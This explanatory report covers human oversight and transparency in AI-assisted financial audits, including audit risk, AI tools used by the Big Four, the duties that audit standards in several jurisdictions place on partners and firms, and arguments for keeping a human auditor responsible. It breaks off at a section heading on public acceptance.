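# Human Oversight and Transparency in AI-Assisted Audits

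## What is an AI-assisted audit?

A financial audit is an independent examination of a company's financial statements that ends in a written opinion on whether they give a fair picture of the company's finances. The company's directors prepare the statements, and an outside accounting firm examines them and signs the opinion. In an AI-assisted audit, the accountants use artificial intelligence to do part of the examination. The software may score every entry in a ledger for signs of error or fraud, summarise contracts and board minutes, or carry out a whole test and draft the conclusion. A human auditor remains responsible for the opinion.

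Audits exist because the people who put money into a company seldom see its books. Shareholders use the company's figures to decide whether to buy or sell, banks to decide whether to lend, and suppliers to decide how much credit to give. Those figures come from managers whose pay and reputation may depend on them. An auditor has the access these outsiders lack, can ask for the invoice behind a figure, and should have no stake in what it shows.

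### What the opinion promises

Auditors can give a favourable opinion even if some figures are wrong, because they look for material misstatements. These are errors or omissions, deliberate or not, that could reasonably be expected to influence decisions people make based on the accounts. Auditors set a monetary threshold for each company, usually a percentage of profit, revenue or assets. If the threshold is £2 million, a single overstatement of £50,000 would not normally affect the opinion, but forty such overstatements would reach the threshold. A small error can also be material because of its nature, for example if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a payment to a director.

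The opinion offers reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Confidence cannot be absolute because auditors usually test samples, many figures are estimates about the future (such as how many customers will never pay), and a manager who commits fraud may forge documents or involve colleagues. An auditor can therefore do careful work and still sign off accounts that later prove false. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, mentions this limit in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) when it discusses how many faulty outputs a firm may tolerate from an AI tool.

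Audit evidence is the information an auditor uses to reach conclusions, such as invoices, contracts, stock counts, recalculations and answers from staff. Its quality matters as much as its quantity. For example, a letter that a bank sends straight to the auditor is more persuasive than a copy of a bank statement that the company hands over. An AI tool's output may serve as evidence itself, or it may only help the auditor decide where to look for evidence. A firm needs much more confidence in the tool when the output serves as evidence.

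Auditors also need professional scepticism, which means a questioning attitude and a critical assessment of evidence. When told that a large sale on the last day of the year was genuine, a sceptical auditor asks for the delivery note and then checks whether the goods came back in January. The team records its work and conclusions in the audit file, which inspectors can later read.

### The audit risk model

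Auditors plan how much testing to do with the help of a short equation:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a favourable opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement arises, leaving aside the company's controls. It is higher for a complicated estimate than for a bank balance. Control risk is the chance that those controls, such as a second signature on large payments, fail to prevent the misstatement or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures also miss it.

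Suppose the auditor wants audit risk of no more than 5%, sets inherent risk at its maximum of 100%, and judges that the company's controls would miss half of all material misstatements (a control risk of 50%). Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 0.50) = 0.10, or 10%, so the auditor has to design tests that would miss a material misstatement no more than one time in ten. If the controls turned out to stop no material misstatements, control risk would rise to 100% and the permitted detection risk would fall to 5%, so the auditor would need more or better tests.

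Inherent and control risk come from the company, and the auditor can only assess them. The auditor's work changes detection risk. The percentages suggest more precision than is possible in practice, and many auditors grade the risks as high, medium or low instead. Multiplying the risks also treats them as independent, which they may not be. For example, a dishonest finance director makes misstatement more likely and can also override the controls.

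AI tools can improve the assessment of inherent and control risk, for example by flagging a dispute that is easy to miss in the board minutes. They can also lower detection risk by testing more items or finding patterns that a sample would miss. But a tool can produce faulty output, and the FRC accepts that a firm may tolerate a higher risk of this if the expected audit risk is still lower than under the alternative procedures.

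A hypothetical example illustrates this trade-off. A traditional sample test misses a material misstatement 10% of the time. An AI test misses only 4% when it works properly, but 5% of the time it fails unnoticed and its output is worthless. The AI test's overall miss rate is 0.95 × 4% + 5%, or 8.8%, which is still better than the sample test's. If the rate of unnoticed failure doubles to 10%, the AI test's miss rate rises to 13.6%, which is worse. The case for the tool therefore depends heavily on how often it fails without anyone noticing. Testing beforehand lets the firm estimate that rate, and human checking during the audit is supposed to reduce it.

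### The parties

The audited entity, which auditors also call the client, is the company whose accounts the auditor examines. The company pays for the audit, although the audit is largely for its investors' benefit. A committee of the company's board usually oversees the auditor to keep the auditor independent.

The audit firm employs the team, writes the methodology the team follows, and chooses the AI tools. Four networks, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, dominate the audits of large companies. Each consists of legally separate national firms, so an announcement by KPMG's US firm does not necessarily apply to KPMG in London. The engagement partner is the named auditor responsible for one audit and its opinion. According to a factsheet on the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, the firm and this partner remain fully responsible for audit quality when they use AI tools.

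AI has added model vendors to the parties involved in an audit, because audit firms rarely train large models themselves. KPMG's US firm lists Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft and OpenAI among its technology suppliers, and EY builds its agents on Microsoft's cloud. The FRC notes that a vendor may decline to disclose a model's training data. The partner responsible for the audit may therefore know less about the tool than a supplier that has no part in the audit opinion.

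Regulators inspect completed audits, including the FRC in the UK and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States. In its annual review, the FRC (2026) combines inspections of individual audit files with an assessment of each firm's system of quality management, the internal arrangements meant to make good audits routine.

### Three kinds of tool

**Anomaly detection** starts from the ledger, the company's record of its transactions. For each journal entry, the software receives the date, the amount, the accounts affected and often the name of the person who posted it. It returns a score for each entry or a ranked list. Some scoring follows fixed rules, such as flagging round sums just below an approval limit, and some uses statistics or machine learning, where a model learns what is usual in the data and flags departures from it. KPMG has added software from an outside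 vendor, MindBridge, to its audit platform, and The Accountant reports that this software combines all of these methods. Journal entries are a natural place to look for fraud because a manager who wants to inflate profit will usually have to post an entry to do it. XBRL International (2025) reported that the FRC built the worked example in its 2025 guidance around journal entries.

Anomaly-scoring tools are attractive because they cover every entry, whereas a traditional test might examine sixty. But the FRC warns that results about a whole population may be less conclusive about each item in it. An auditor who traces sixty sales to delivery notes learns a good deal about those sales, while a low anomaly score provides only a little evidence about an entry and does not show that the sale took place. High scores also need interpretation. Practitioners at PKF, a network of accounting firms,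 describe on Mondaq a mid-sized company whose transactions all went through such tools. Some of the flagged items were ordinary business complexity, and the audit team had to use its judgement and the materiality threshold to sort them.

**Language models** take a written instruction, called a prompt, usually along with some documents, and return text. A large language model generates that text from statistical patterns learnt from a very large body of writing. In an audit, the documents might be contracts, leases, invoices or board minutes, and the output might be a summary, a translation, a list of extracted terms or a draft working paper. KPMG's US firm has added generative AI to its audit platform, and KPMG (2024) gives the example of an assistant that helps review meeting minutes and flag possible accounting and fraud risks.

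These models save time on reading, but their mistakes look just like their correct work. The PKF practitioners say that searching accounting standards used to take a junior an hour and now takes minutes. They have also seen a model cite standards that do not exist, and they worry that inexperienced staff would not recognise the error. An accurate output can also mislead. In an example from the FRC, a tool checks a set of contracts for leases and summarises the relevant clauses. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts may never look for the contracts' other obligations.

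**Agentic systems** are given a goal and access to data and other software, and carry out several steps towards the goal with some autonomy. Usually one language model, the orchestrator, breaks the goal into tasks, assigns them to other components and combines the results. A typical job is vouching, which means tracing a recorded expense to the document behind it. KPMG (2025) named vouching among the first uses of its audit agents. An agentic system might select the expenses, extract dates and amounts from the invoices, compare these with the ledger and draft the working paper. The output is close to a finished piece of audit work and includes a preliminary conclusion.

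KPMG's UK firm has run the largest trial on public record so far. It used more than 100 AI agents on the accounts of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized listed companies, according to *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented the work and drafted conclusions. A conventional team audited the same accounts in parallel, and KPMG did not rely on the agents' work for its opinion. Cath Burnet, the firm's UK head of audit, said that the AI went deeper than the regular team in several cases and sometimes asked "better questions". In one area, a person had to step in after an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. KPMG was describing its own experiment on one company, and there are no published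 figures on what either team found or missed.

### Oversight and transparency

A human in the loop is a person who directs, authorises or reviews an AI system's actions or outputs while it is in use. The amount of involvement varies, and the FRC distinguishes review from oversight. Review is a human check of the tool's final output. Oversight happens earlier, at control points, which are defined moments when an agentic system's work goes to a person for checking or a decision. With the vouching agent, review means reading the finished working paper, while oversight might mean approving the selection of expenses before the agent opens any invoice. The difference matters because a poor selection can produce a working paper in which every comparison is correct but the doubtful expenses never appear.

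Transparency and explainability are also easy to confuse. Transparency is access to information about a system, including its data, design, tests, use and limits. Explainability is the extent to which people can understand why a tool behaved or decided as it did. A firm can have much of one and little of the other. Burnet told the Financial Times that KPMG's experimental system records the agents' interactions with documents down to individual characters, with timestamps. An auditor can use such a log to see which clause an agent used, but may still not know why the model drew a particular conclusion from it. Large language models are generally opaque, meaning that their users cannot inspect their internal processing or cannot follow it. According to the FRC (2025), how much explanation an auditor needs depends on the context and on how the tool is used.

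### Adoption by late 2026

By late 2026 all of the Big Four had moved beyond isolated tools, though not equally far, and most of the figures come from the firms themselves. In April 2026 EY announced that it was building a multi-agent system into Canvas, its global audit platform. EY (2026) claims that this puts AI into all phases of the audit, across 130,000 staff and 160,000 engagements, and expects the technology to support every audit activity from end to end by 2028. These numbers describe the platform's reach more than the agents' use, since EY's audit technology page gives the same figure of more than 160,000 for all the audits it manages in a year. A team with access to the agents may use them for many tests or hardly any, and EY's announcement does not include a count of the audits in which agents did substantial work.

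Deloitte (2026) made a similar claim in June, when it launched a network of agents on its Omnia platform for nearly 85,000 audit and assurance staff. PwC has run several parallel audits to test AI without relying on it, according to the Irish Times report.

KPMG's claims are narrower and therefore more informative. On 17 November 2026, its US firm announced the rollout of KPMG Clara intelligence, a set of agents within its Clara audit platform. The agents draft preliminary risk assessments, help test controls and samples, and analyse all transactions in selected areas of an audit. KPMG (2026) says the rollout reached more than 125 US teams and 500 teams globally during the year. The firm aims to use the system in all its US audits of private companies in 2027, with a phased introduction for public companies. It also says analysing all transactions shortened timelines by up to three and a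 half weeks on some engagements, which leaves the typical saving unknown.

Nineteen months earlier, the firm had announced that its first audit agents would serve more than 95,000 auditors. The two figures are not directly comparable because the products differ, but the number of auditors cited in a launch announcement is evidently a poor guide to actual use. Burnet said in November that the technology to run thousands of fully AI-based audits was not yet available, and that few clients had clean enough data. KPMG's UK firm plans to extend its experiment to up to 20 larger audits.

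Adoption is slower outside the largest firms. In *AI – the future of audit*, Jones and Highley (2026), two lawyers who write about the UK market, say the six biggest firms are investing heavily while much of the wider market waits to see what the technology will cost and how regulators will treat it.

There is little independent evidence of how the tools affect audit quality. *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (Accountancy Age, 2025) reports that when the FRC reviewed the automated tools of large UK firms in 2025, it found that the firms tracked how much staff used them, but all except one had set no measures of the tools' effect on quality. The review did not cover generative AI. DataSnipper, a company that sells audit software, reports that inspections have yet to catch up with the use of AI in audit files, partly because they run about a year behind and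 partly because early generative AI was used mostly for productivity tasks. It also says that the FRC planned to review generative AI at the eight top UK firms later in 2026. An October 2026 report from the Centre for Public Interest Audit, a research group for large audit firms, found that 23% of audit committee chairs, who oversee auditors on a company's behalf, had only "limited" confidence in AI.

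## What do audit rules require people to do when AI does the work?

Standard-setters wrote most binding audit rules for human teams using ordinary software. The rules require named people to supervise the work and judge the evidence, and require firms to use suitable technology, but they hardly mention AI. In the United States, AI audit tools are common but fall largely under "existing legacy standards", according to CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1*, an overview from California's accountancy society. Regulators and professional bodies have since published guidance on applying these duties to AI. That guidance isn't binding, so an engagement partner deciding how closely to check an AI agent's work has to infer much of the answer.

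### The engagement partner's duties

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), on which most countries outside the United States base their own standards. Each ISA contains requirements, which auditors must follow, and application material, which explains the requirements without adding to them. Most of what the IAASB has written about technology is in the application material.

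ISA 220 (Revised) deals with quality in a single audit and applies to accounting periods that began on or after 15 December 2022. It makes the engagement partner responsible for directing and supervising the team and reviewing its work. Directing means explaining to team members what their tasks are for and what could go wrong. Supervising means following their progress and dealing with problems as they come up. Reviewing means that a more experienced colleague checks that a team member did the work properly and that it supports the conclusion. This sense of review is older and wider than the one in the FRC's guidance on AI.

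The partner must also be involved enough throughout the audit to determine whether the team's significant judgements and conclusions are appropriate. This includes reading the documentation on those judgements while the audit is under way. Before signing, the partner must determine that the team has obtained enough suitable evidence. These duties are the same whether a person or a machine drafted the working papers. If an AI agent drafts the preliminary risk assessment, as KPMG's agents do, the partner must still decide whether it is right.

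The partner's duty to supervise the agent is less clear. Under ISA 220, the engagement team consists of partners, staff and other individuals who perform audit procedures. An AI system is not an individual, so it counts as a technological resource, like a spreadsheet. The standard therefore requires direction and supervision of the people who use it, and review of their work. If a trainee has an agent vouch 400 expenses, someone more experienced must direct the trainee and review the trainee's work, but no requirement specifies how many of the agent's comparisons either of them has to repeat.

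ISA 220 limits the partner's discretion, though, by requiring the partner to determine that the extent of supervision and review suits the audit and the resources the team is using. An agent that selects expenses, reads invoices and drafts a conclusion can go wrong in more ways than a spreadsheet, so a partner would struggle to justify treating the two alike. In the application material, the IAASB lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough challenge, among the obstacles to professional scepticism. It also mentions the risk that a team will rely too much on a technological tool's output. An inspector could reasonably ask how the team dealt with that risk, even though the standard prescribes no particular check.

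### The firm's duties

International Standard on Quality Management 1 (ISQM 1) applies to the firm as a whole. It must set quality objectives, identify what could stop it from meeting them, design responses to those risks and monitor whether the responses work. The firm's leaders must evaluate the whole system at least once a year.

One of the compulsory objectives requires the firm to obtain or develop, implement, maintain and use appropriate technological resources. Another covers resources from outside suppliers, so a firm that builds its agents on a vendor's model must determine that the model is suitable.

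For example, a firm might use a language model to extract termination clauses from contracts. One risk is that the vendor updates the model during the audit season and the tool starts to miss clauses. The firm could respond by rerunning the tool after every update on 200 contracts whose clauses it already knows, and withdrawing the tool if it misses more than a set number. It could then monitor this response by rechecking contracts from finished audits. ISQM 1 requires the firm to identify and respond to such risks, but the firm chooses the test contracts and the pass mark.

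In the application material, the IAASB suggests that firms making that choice consider whether the data going into a tool are complete, whether the tool operates as designed, whether its output suits the intended purpose, and whether staff need special skills to use it. It adds that a firm may prohibit a tool until the firm has approved it. Certification, a firm's own process for establishing that a tool works for a stated use, is a natural way to meet these expectations, but the requirements of ISQM 1 do not mention it by name. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) lists tool certification among the subjects on which the board thinks firms need guidance.

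### The IAASB's proposals and guides of 2026

More than 240 people from six continents took part in the roundtables behind that document, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026). A key message was that ISQM 1 and ISA 220 already provide a strong foundation, but participants wanted practical help applying them. The IAASB says it chose guidance instead of new rules because it can produce guidance quickly, update it as the technology changes, and make it usable by both small and large firms.

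The decision rests on what IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Workstream* calls a "working hypothesis" that the existing quality standards, with some additional support, could be a sound basis for managing the risks of new technologies. The board has not yet been able to test this. Inspection results would be the obvious test, but inspectors have seen little AI in audit files so far.

The first part of the guidance came out on 11 November 2026. According to IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*, it consists of an introduction and Guide 1, which explains what an AI-enabled tool is, describes its life cycle, and separates the firm's responsibilities from those of the team on an individual audit. The guides add no requirements, so a firm may ignore them and still comply with the standards if it meets the underlying duties another way.

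Guide 2, on what a firm should do before it deploys a tool, should appear in January or February 2027. Guide 3, on use and oversight during an audit, should follow in April or May, and an edition that includes Guide 4, on monitoring after deployment, in July or August. Guide 3 will address the partner's problem with the trainee and the 400 expenses, but by the time it appears, many teams will have finished their audits of companies' 2026 accounts, some of them with the help of agents.

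The IAASB's other step could change the binding rules. On 5 August 2026 it proposed revisions to three standards:

- ISA 330, on how auditors respond to the risks they have identified
- ISA 500, on audit evidence
- ISA 520, on analytical procedures, in which an auditor compares figures with what other data would lead one to expect

IAASB (2026) says the drafts redefine audit evidence for a digital environment, strengthen the requirements for evaluating whether information is relevant and reliable, and put more emphasis on the purpose of each procedure. The drafts are not yet binding, and comments are due by 15 December 2026.

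The emphasis on purpose may matter most for AI tools, because they blur a distinction the standards depend on. Auditors carry out risk assessment procedures to find out where misstatements are likely, and then further procedures, such as tracing sales to delivery notes, to find out whether misstatements are there. A tool that compares all two million of a retailer's sales with its payment and delivery records might do both at once, because it flags the unusual sales and may also provide evidence about the ordinary ones. The IAASB's existing support material, *Using Automated Tools & Techniques in Performing Audit Procedures*, helps auditors decide whether one procedure can serve both purposes. If the new drafts become final, an auditor will have to be clearer about whether the comparison is meant to find suspicious sales or to support a conclusion about all of them.

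The IAASB considered writing rules for particular technologies but decided against it, reasoning that principles would last longer. That is plausible, since a rule drafted in 2023 for chat assistants would fit the agents of 2026 badly. But auditors will probably still have to work out for themselves what counts as reliable output from a language model. According to *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*, the IAASB also plans to look at the standards on external confirmations and inventory, and to consider whether any existing requirement hinders the use of appropriate technology.

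International standards take effect through national adoption, which takes more time. For example, Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, opened its own consultation on the drafts in August with *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026).

### Public companies in the United States

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes separate standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its supervision standard, AS 1201, resembles ISA 220 in substance. The engagement partner, with help from other senior members, should tell team members their responsibilities and direct them to raise significant issues. They should also review the team's work to check whether it was performed and documented, whether it achieved its objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. How much supervision a person needs depends partly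 on the risks in the work and on that person's knowledge, skill and ability.

AS 1201 also concerns team members, so a rule about supervising AI again has to be inferred. A trainee who can trace an invoice by hand may be unable to tell when an agent has traced it wrongly. Under the skill factor, that trainee would then need closer supervision with the agent than without it.

The PCAOB has gone further than the IAASB on electronic evidence. In June 2024 it adopted amendments on technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to analyse electronic information. The amendments apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to a bulletin from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms (CAQ, 2025). For companies that report by calendar year, they first apply to the 2026 accounts.

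Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, the evidence standard, is directly relevant to vouching agents, although the board did not write the amendments specifically for AI. It covers information that a company received electronically from someone else and then gave to the auditor, such as a supplier's invoice. The auditor should find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, then test either whether the company modified it or the controls that protect it. Without this step, an agent could match 400 invoices to the ledger without error, but the result would be worthless if a manager had edited the invoices first. The board issued a policy statement on the paragraph in September 2025, and its staff published examples in October.

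Other amendments cover items that an analysis flags for investigation. They also require an auditor who uses one analysis for more than one purpose to achieve the objective of each procedure. The comparison of two million sales would therefore have to meet the standard for a risk assessment and, separately, the standard for a test of the sales.

The PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, applies to firms as a whole and takes effect on 15 December 2026, a year later than the board first planned. The version the board adopted in 2024 contains an objective for technological resources similar to the one in ISQM 1. The board amended the standard on 9 September 2026, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approved the amendments on 2 November, according to PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. CAQ (2026) reported in September that PCAOB staff had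 published questions and answers to help firms prepare.

It is less certain whether the PCAOB will write rules specifically for AI. It invited public comment on its priorities in the spring, and *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that dozens of letters named AI and private equity's investment in accounting firms as top priorities. *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026) reported the resulting agenda on 1 October.

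By November PCAOB's agenda included standard-setting projects on fraud, auditor independence, illegal acts by clients and companies' ability to stay in business, but none devoted to AI. A separate research project on technology could lead to a new standard, staff guidance or only further research. PCAOB also plans staff guidance on how companies and their auditors use "super intelligence", which apparently means AI in general, since the board groups it with data analytics and automation as something auditors increasingly use. Staff guidance would help auditors apply the existing standards, but the near-term agenda leaves AS 1201 as the main binding rule on supervision.

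### Private companies in the United States

US auditors of private companies follow standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In October 2026 the institute issued a nonbinding practice aid on AI. Half of it covers companies' use of AI in their accounts, and half covers auditors' own tools.

The second half of the AICPA's guidance gives engagement partners unusually concrete tasks. They should understand the team's AI tools, confirm that the firm has approved them, and make sure that staff use them correctly, according to Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*. Teams should also plan how they will use AI in each audit. An inspector could easily check whether the firm had approved a tool, but it would be harder to check whether a partner understood it. Understanding a tool might mean knowing what it is for, what errors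 it tends to make, or how the model inside it works, and these require very different amounts of knowledge. The AICPA plans to add more questions and answers to this half.

### India and the United Kingdom

India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA), published the most detailed list of duties in July 2026. Its *General Principles for Technology Adoption in Audit* (2026) sets out ten principles for tools ranging from simple data analytics to agentic systems. An auditor cannot delegate responsibility for the opinion and may not use a tool to "explain away an inappropriate conclusion". Output from a tool must meet the same standard of relevance and reliability as evidence from any other source.

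NFRA's staff then turn these principles into advice that a team could follow on a Monday morning. Teams should:

- check that data are complete and accurate before feeding them to a tool
- examine the logic behind a risk score as well as the score
- periodically test items that a tool has classed as low risk
- reassess their planned procedures if anyone changes the tool's settings partway through the audit

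Firms should evaluate tools themselves instead of relying on a vendor's claims. They should also check riskier tools more thoroughly, because an agent that selects and tests samples needs more validation than a translation aid. When a tool saves time, auditors should not cut the time for review and challenge, even if doing so is commercially tempting.

NFRA staff write that firms "must" validate tools before using them on a live audit, and they expect firms to be able to show evidence of the changes they make, but the disclaimer describes the note as an awareness document, not a standard or even a recommendation of the authority. The staff reconcile the two by presenting each principle as an existing obligation applied to technology. This is convincing for some points, since India's evidence standard already requires auditors to evaluate reliability. The advice to retest low-risk items follows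 less directly, because although it is a sensible way to meet the general duty, an auditor could argue that another method would work as well.

The UK's position on responsibility is the same. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) traces it to existing auditing standards.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a binding rule on human oversight of AI, would seem an obvious source of duties for auditors. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A companion rule requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

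But the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and ordinary audit tools do not appear to qualify. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use is listed in Annex III. The list includes recruitment, access to education, law enforcement and credit scoring of individuals. It does not include auditing company accounts, so a tool that vouches expenses or scores journal entries would fall outside Article 14.

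Article 14 can still affect an audit firm in limited ways. A firm that used AI to monitor and evaluate its own staff could fall under the employment category. A bank's model for scoring loan applicants is also on the list, so an auditor may encounter Article 14 as a rule the client must follow.

The duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

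### Explicit duties, inferred duties and prohibitions

The binding standards explicitly require partners to supervise their teams and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. They also require firms to use appropriate technology, and auditors to consider whether the information they use as evidence is relevant and reliable.

A duty to check an AI tool's output has to be inferred from these requirements. If a team uses the output as evidence, the auditor must consider its reliability, and so clearly needs some basis for trusting it. The standards leave open what that basis should be. One firm might have a person recheck every output, while another might recheck a sample. A third might argue that its certification tests showed an error rate so low that nobody needs to recheck individual outputs. That argument is in tension with the partner's duty to fit supervision to the resources in use,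 particularly for an agent that drafts conclusions, but no binding requirement expressly rules it out. Duties to set control points and to retest a tool after a model update are also inferred, even though regulators widely recommend both practices.

None of the instruments discussed here forbids an AI system from carrying out an audit procedure. NFRA states that its principles neither mandate nor prohibit any specific tool. Ho's *AICPA Issues Technical Q&As on Technology Use in Financial Statement Audits* reports that the AICPA's October 2025 questions and answers present technology as a way to improve risk assessment and tailor procedures. The IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2025) similarly uses the term "technology-enabled procedures" for procedures that auditors perform by using technology. On this view, an auditor who uses an AI agent to vouch 400 expenses has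 still performed the test.

People must still do some tasks because of how the standards define them. The engagement partner has to be an individual, so software cannot take the role or make the partner's final decision about the evidence. The international standard on risk assessment, ISA 315, requires the partner and other key team members to discuss where the accounts might be misstated, and a memo from an AI agent would not meet that requirement. An agent could prepare the agenda and carry out most of the tests that follow from the discussion.

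| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Binding? | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| International | ISA 220 (Revised) | Yes, where adopted | The partner directs and supervises the team, ensures review of its work, and decides whether the evidence is sufficient |
| International | ISQM 1 | Yes, where adopted | The firm uses appropriate technology, responds to its risks and monitors the results |
| International | Proposed ISA 330, 500 and 520 | Not yet; comments due 15 December 2026 | Auditors would evaluate relevance and reliability under stronger requirements |
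| International | IAASB guides on AI-enabled tools | No | Firms and teams get help in applying ISQM 1 and ISA 220 |
| US, public companies | AS 1201 | Yes | The partner supervises team members and reviews their work |
| US, public companies | Amendments on technology-assisted analysis | Yes, for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 | Auditors test the reliability of outside information that the company supplies electronically |
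| US, public companies | QC 1000 | Yes, from 15 December 2026 | The firm runs a quality control system that covers its technology |
| US, private companies | AICPA practice aid | No | The partner understands the tools, confirms the firm's approval and ensures correct use |
| India | NFRA staff note | No, but it restates binding duties | Auditors evaluate tool output like other evidence; firms validate tools before use and monitor them |
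| UK | FRC guidance | No; the underlying standards bind | The human auditor remains accountable |
| EU | AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | Nothing for ordinary audit tools, which are not on the high-risk list |

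## Why keep a human expert responsible?

Audit rules make a named person answer for the opinion, but standard-setters seldom argue for this requirement. It combines accountability, meaning that somebody should bear the consequences if the opinion is wrong, with checking, meaning that somebody should examine the AI system's work before anyone relies on it. In principle, a firm could have accountability without much checking if a partner relied almost entirely on certification tests. The usual arguments for human responsibility support the two ideas to different degrees, and some depend more than others on how often today's models make mistakes.

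### Sanctions

A person who can lose money, a licence or a reputation has a reason to take care, but an AI system has nothing comparable to lose. The FRC (2026) relies on this reasoning about people in its account of its enforcement work. Its head of enforcement, Penrose Foss, says that holding people to account and explaining the findings in full has "educative and deterrent value".

A name on the audit opinion does little without enforcement, because the incentive to check carefully depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Suppose extra checking costs a firm £20,000 and cuts the chance of a serious audit failure from 2% to 1%. If every failure led to a fine, the checking would pay for itself once the fine exceeded £2 million, because 1% of £2 million is £20,000. If the regulator found only half of the failures, the fine would have to exceed £4 million.

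Enforcement against auditors has recently weakened in the United States. BriefGlance's *Auditor Enforcement Drops 33% in 2025* reports that total monetary sanctions fell by 66% that year, to $17.9 million. It is too early to see any effect on audit quality. The latest inspections generally covered financial years ending in 2024, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), so auditors had finished much of the inspected work before enforcement slowed.

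The British record fits the argument better. In City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief*, the FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, says that audit quality has "tracked consistently upwards" since the corporate collapses of 2018. According to the same article, the regulator has also become tougher over the years and issued fines in the millions. But the four largest firms also agreed to separate their audit practices from their other businesses, and the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) credits that separation with some of the improvement.

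This argument would still hold if the model were more accurate. Somebody would still have to choose the model, give it complete data and withdraw it when it stopped working, and that person would need a reason to do these things well. However, the argument is stronger for holding a person accountable than for having a person check the model's output. A regulator can also fine a firm, but a large firm's partners share the cost, whereas an individual who loses a licence bears that loss alone.

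Sanctions can only improve what a person can influence. Loftus, in *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?*, makes this point about British financial firms, where the law holds a named manager responsible for each area. The responsibility is clear, but it is much less clear how the manager can meet it when a system works faster than any human overseer. Auditors have the same problem if they sign for work they cannot realistically check, whoever the law then holds liable.

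### Questioning management

Moriarty thinks AI cannot replace the auditor's "stock in trade", which he describes as scepticism, the challenge of management and fine judgements. An impairment test, for example, checks whether an asset is still worth the amount in the company's books. If it is not, the company must write it down, so the auditor has to judge whether the company's forecasts justify that amount. Suppose the directors value a factory at £50 million, assuming sales will grow by 8% a year. An AI tool can recalculate the forecast perfectly and compare 8% with past growth. An auditor who has walked through the half-empty factory, and who knows that the finance director's bonus depends on avoiding a write-down, has reasons for doubt that may not be in the data.

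Human auditors often do this badly. In 2025/26, the FRC had findings on impairment in 49% of the inspections that covered it, most often about how auditors evaluated and challenged the key assumptions. In their own analyses, the firms attributed the problems partly to relying too much on the previous year's work and looking for evidence that confirmed what the team already believed. An AI agent could ask the obvious question every year because it has no relationship with the finance director to protect. KPMG's claim that its agents sometimes asked "better questions" than its staff is at least consistent with this.

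Much of the human advantage here depends on the current limits of AI. A future system could read the bonus scheme, analyse video of the factory and interview the finance director. The advantage would then shrink to whatever unrecorded information a person picks up by meeting people, and nobody has measured how much that is worth in an audit.

AI tools may also weaken the skills that justify keeping a human expert responsible. George Botic, then acting chair of the PCAOB, told an accounting conference in December 2025 that AI could reduce the risk of missing unusual patterns but might also erode auditors' scepticism and judgement. NYSSCPA's *PCAOB's Botic Flags Opportunities and Risks in AI* reports that he thought junior auditors would need new ways to learn those skills. If they do not find them, the partners who sign audits in 2040 may have little of the experience their role requires.

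### Different mistakes

A second check is most useful when it fails in different cases from the first. The calculation is simple:

chance that both miss an error = chance that the model misses it × chance that the reviewer misses an error the model has missed

Suppose the model misses 5% of errors and a reviewer working alone would miss 20%. If the two fail independently, only 1% of errors get past both. But the errors the model misses may be the ones that look plausible, such as a well-forged invoice, and the reviewer may read the model's confident conclusion before looking at the evidence. If the reviewer misses 80% of those errors, 4% get past both, and the review has lowered the miss rate by only one percentage point.

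David Gartside, head of digital technology at Grant Thornton, worries that a person who sees only the end result may be unable to spot a fundamental mistake made at the beginning. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Grant Thornton* (2026), a Greek account of a Financial Times report, says he compares the problem to the complacency of drivers in partly automated cars. Ng and Ng write in *Human in the loop* that a reviewer could once ask the preparer how a figure came about. An AI system will also answer that question, but its answer is another generated output and may not describe how it reached the figure. It takes experiments to measure how often reviewers catch errors in these conditions.

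This argument also depends heavily on the model's accuracy. If a model gets 999 of 1,000 comparisons right, the reviewer can correct at most one. If the reviewer also wrongly overrules five correct ones, the review adds more errors than it removes, although a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed misstatement. A different model might also do the second check instead of a human, provided that it does not share the first model's weaknesses.

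### Public acceptance

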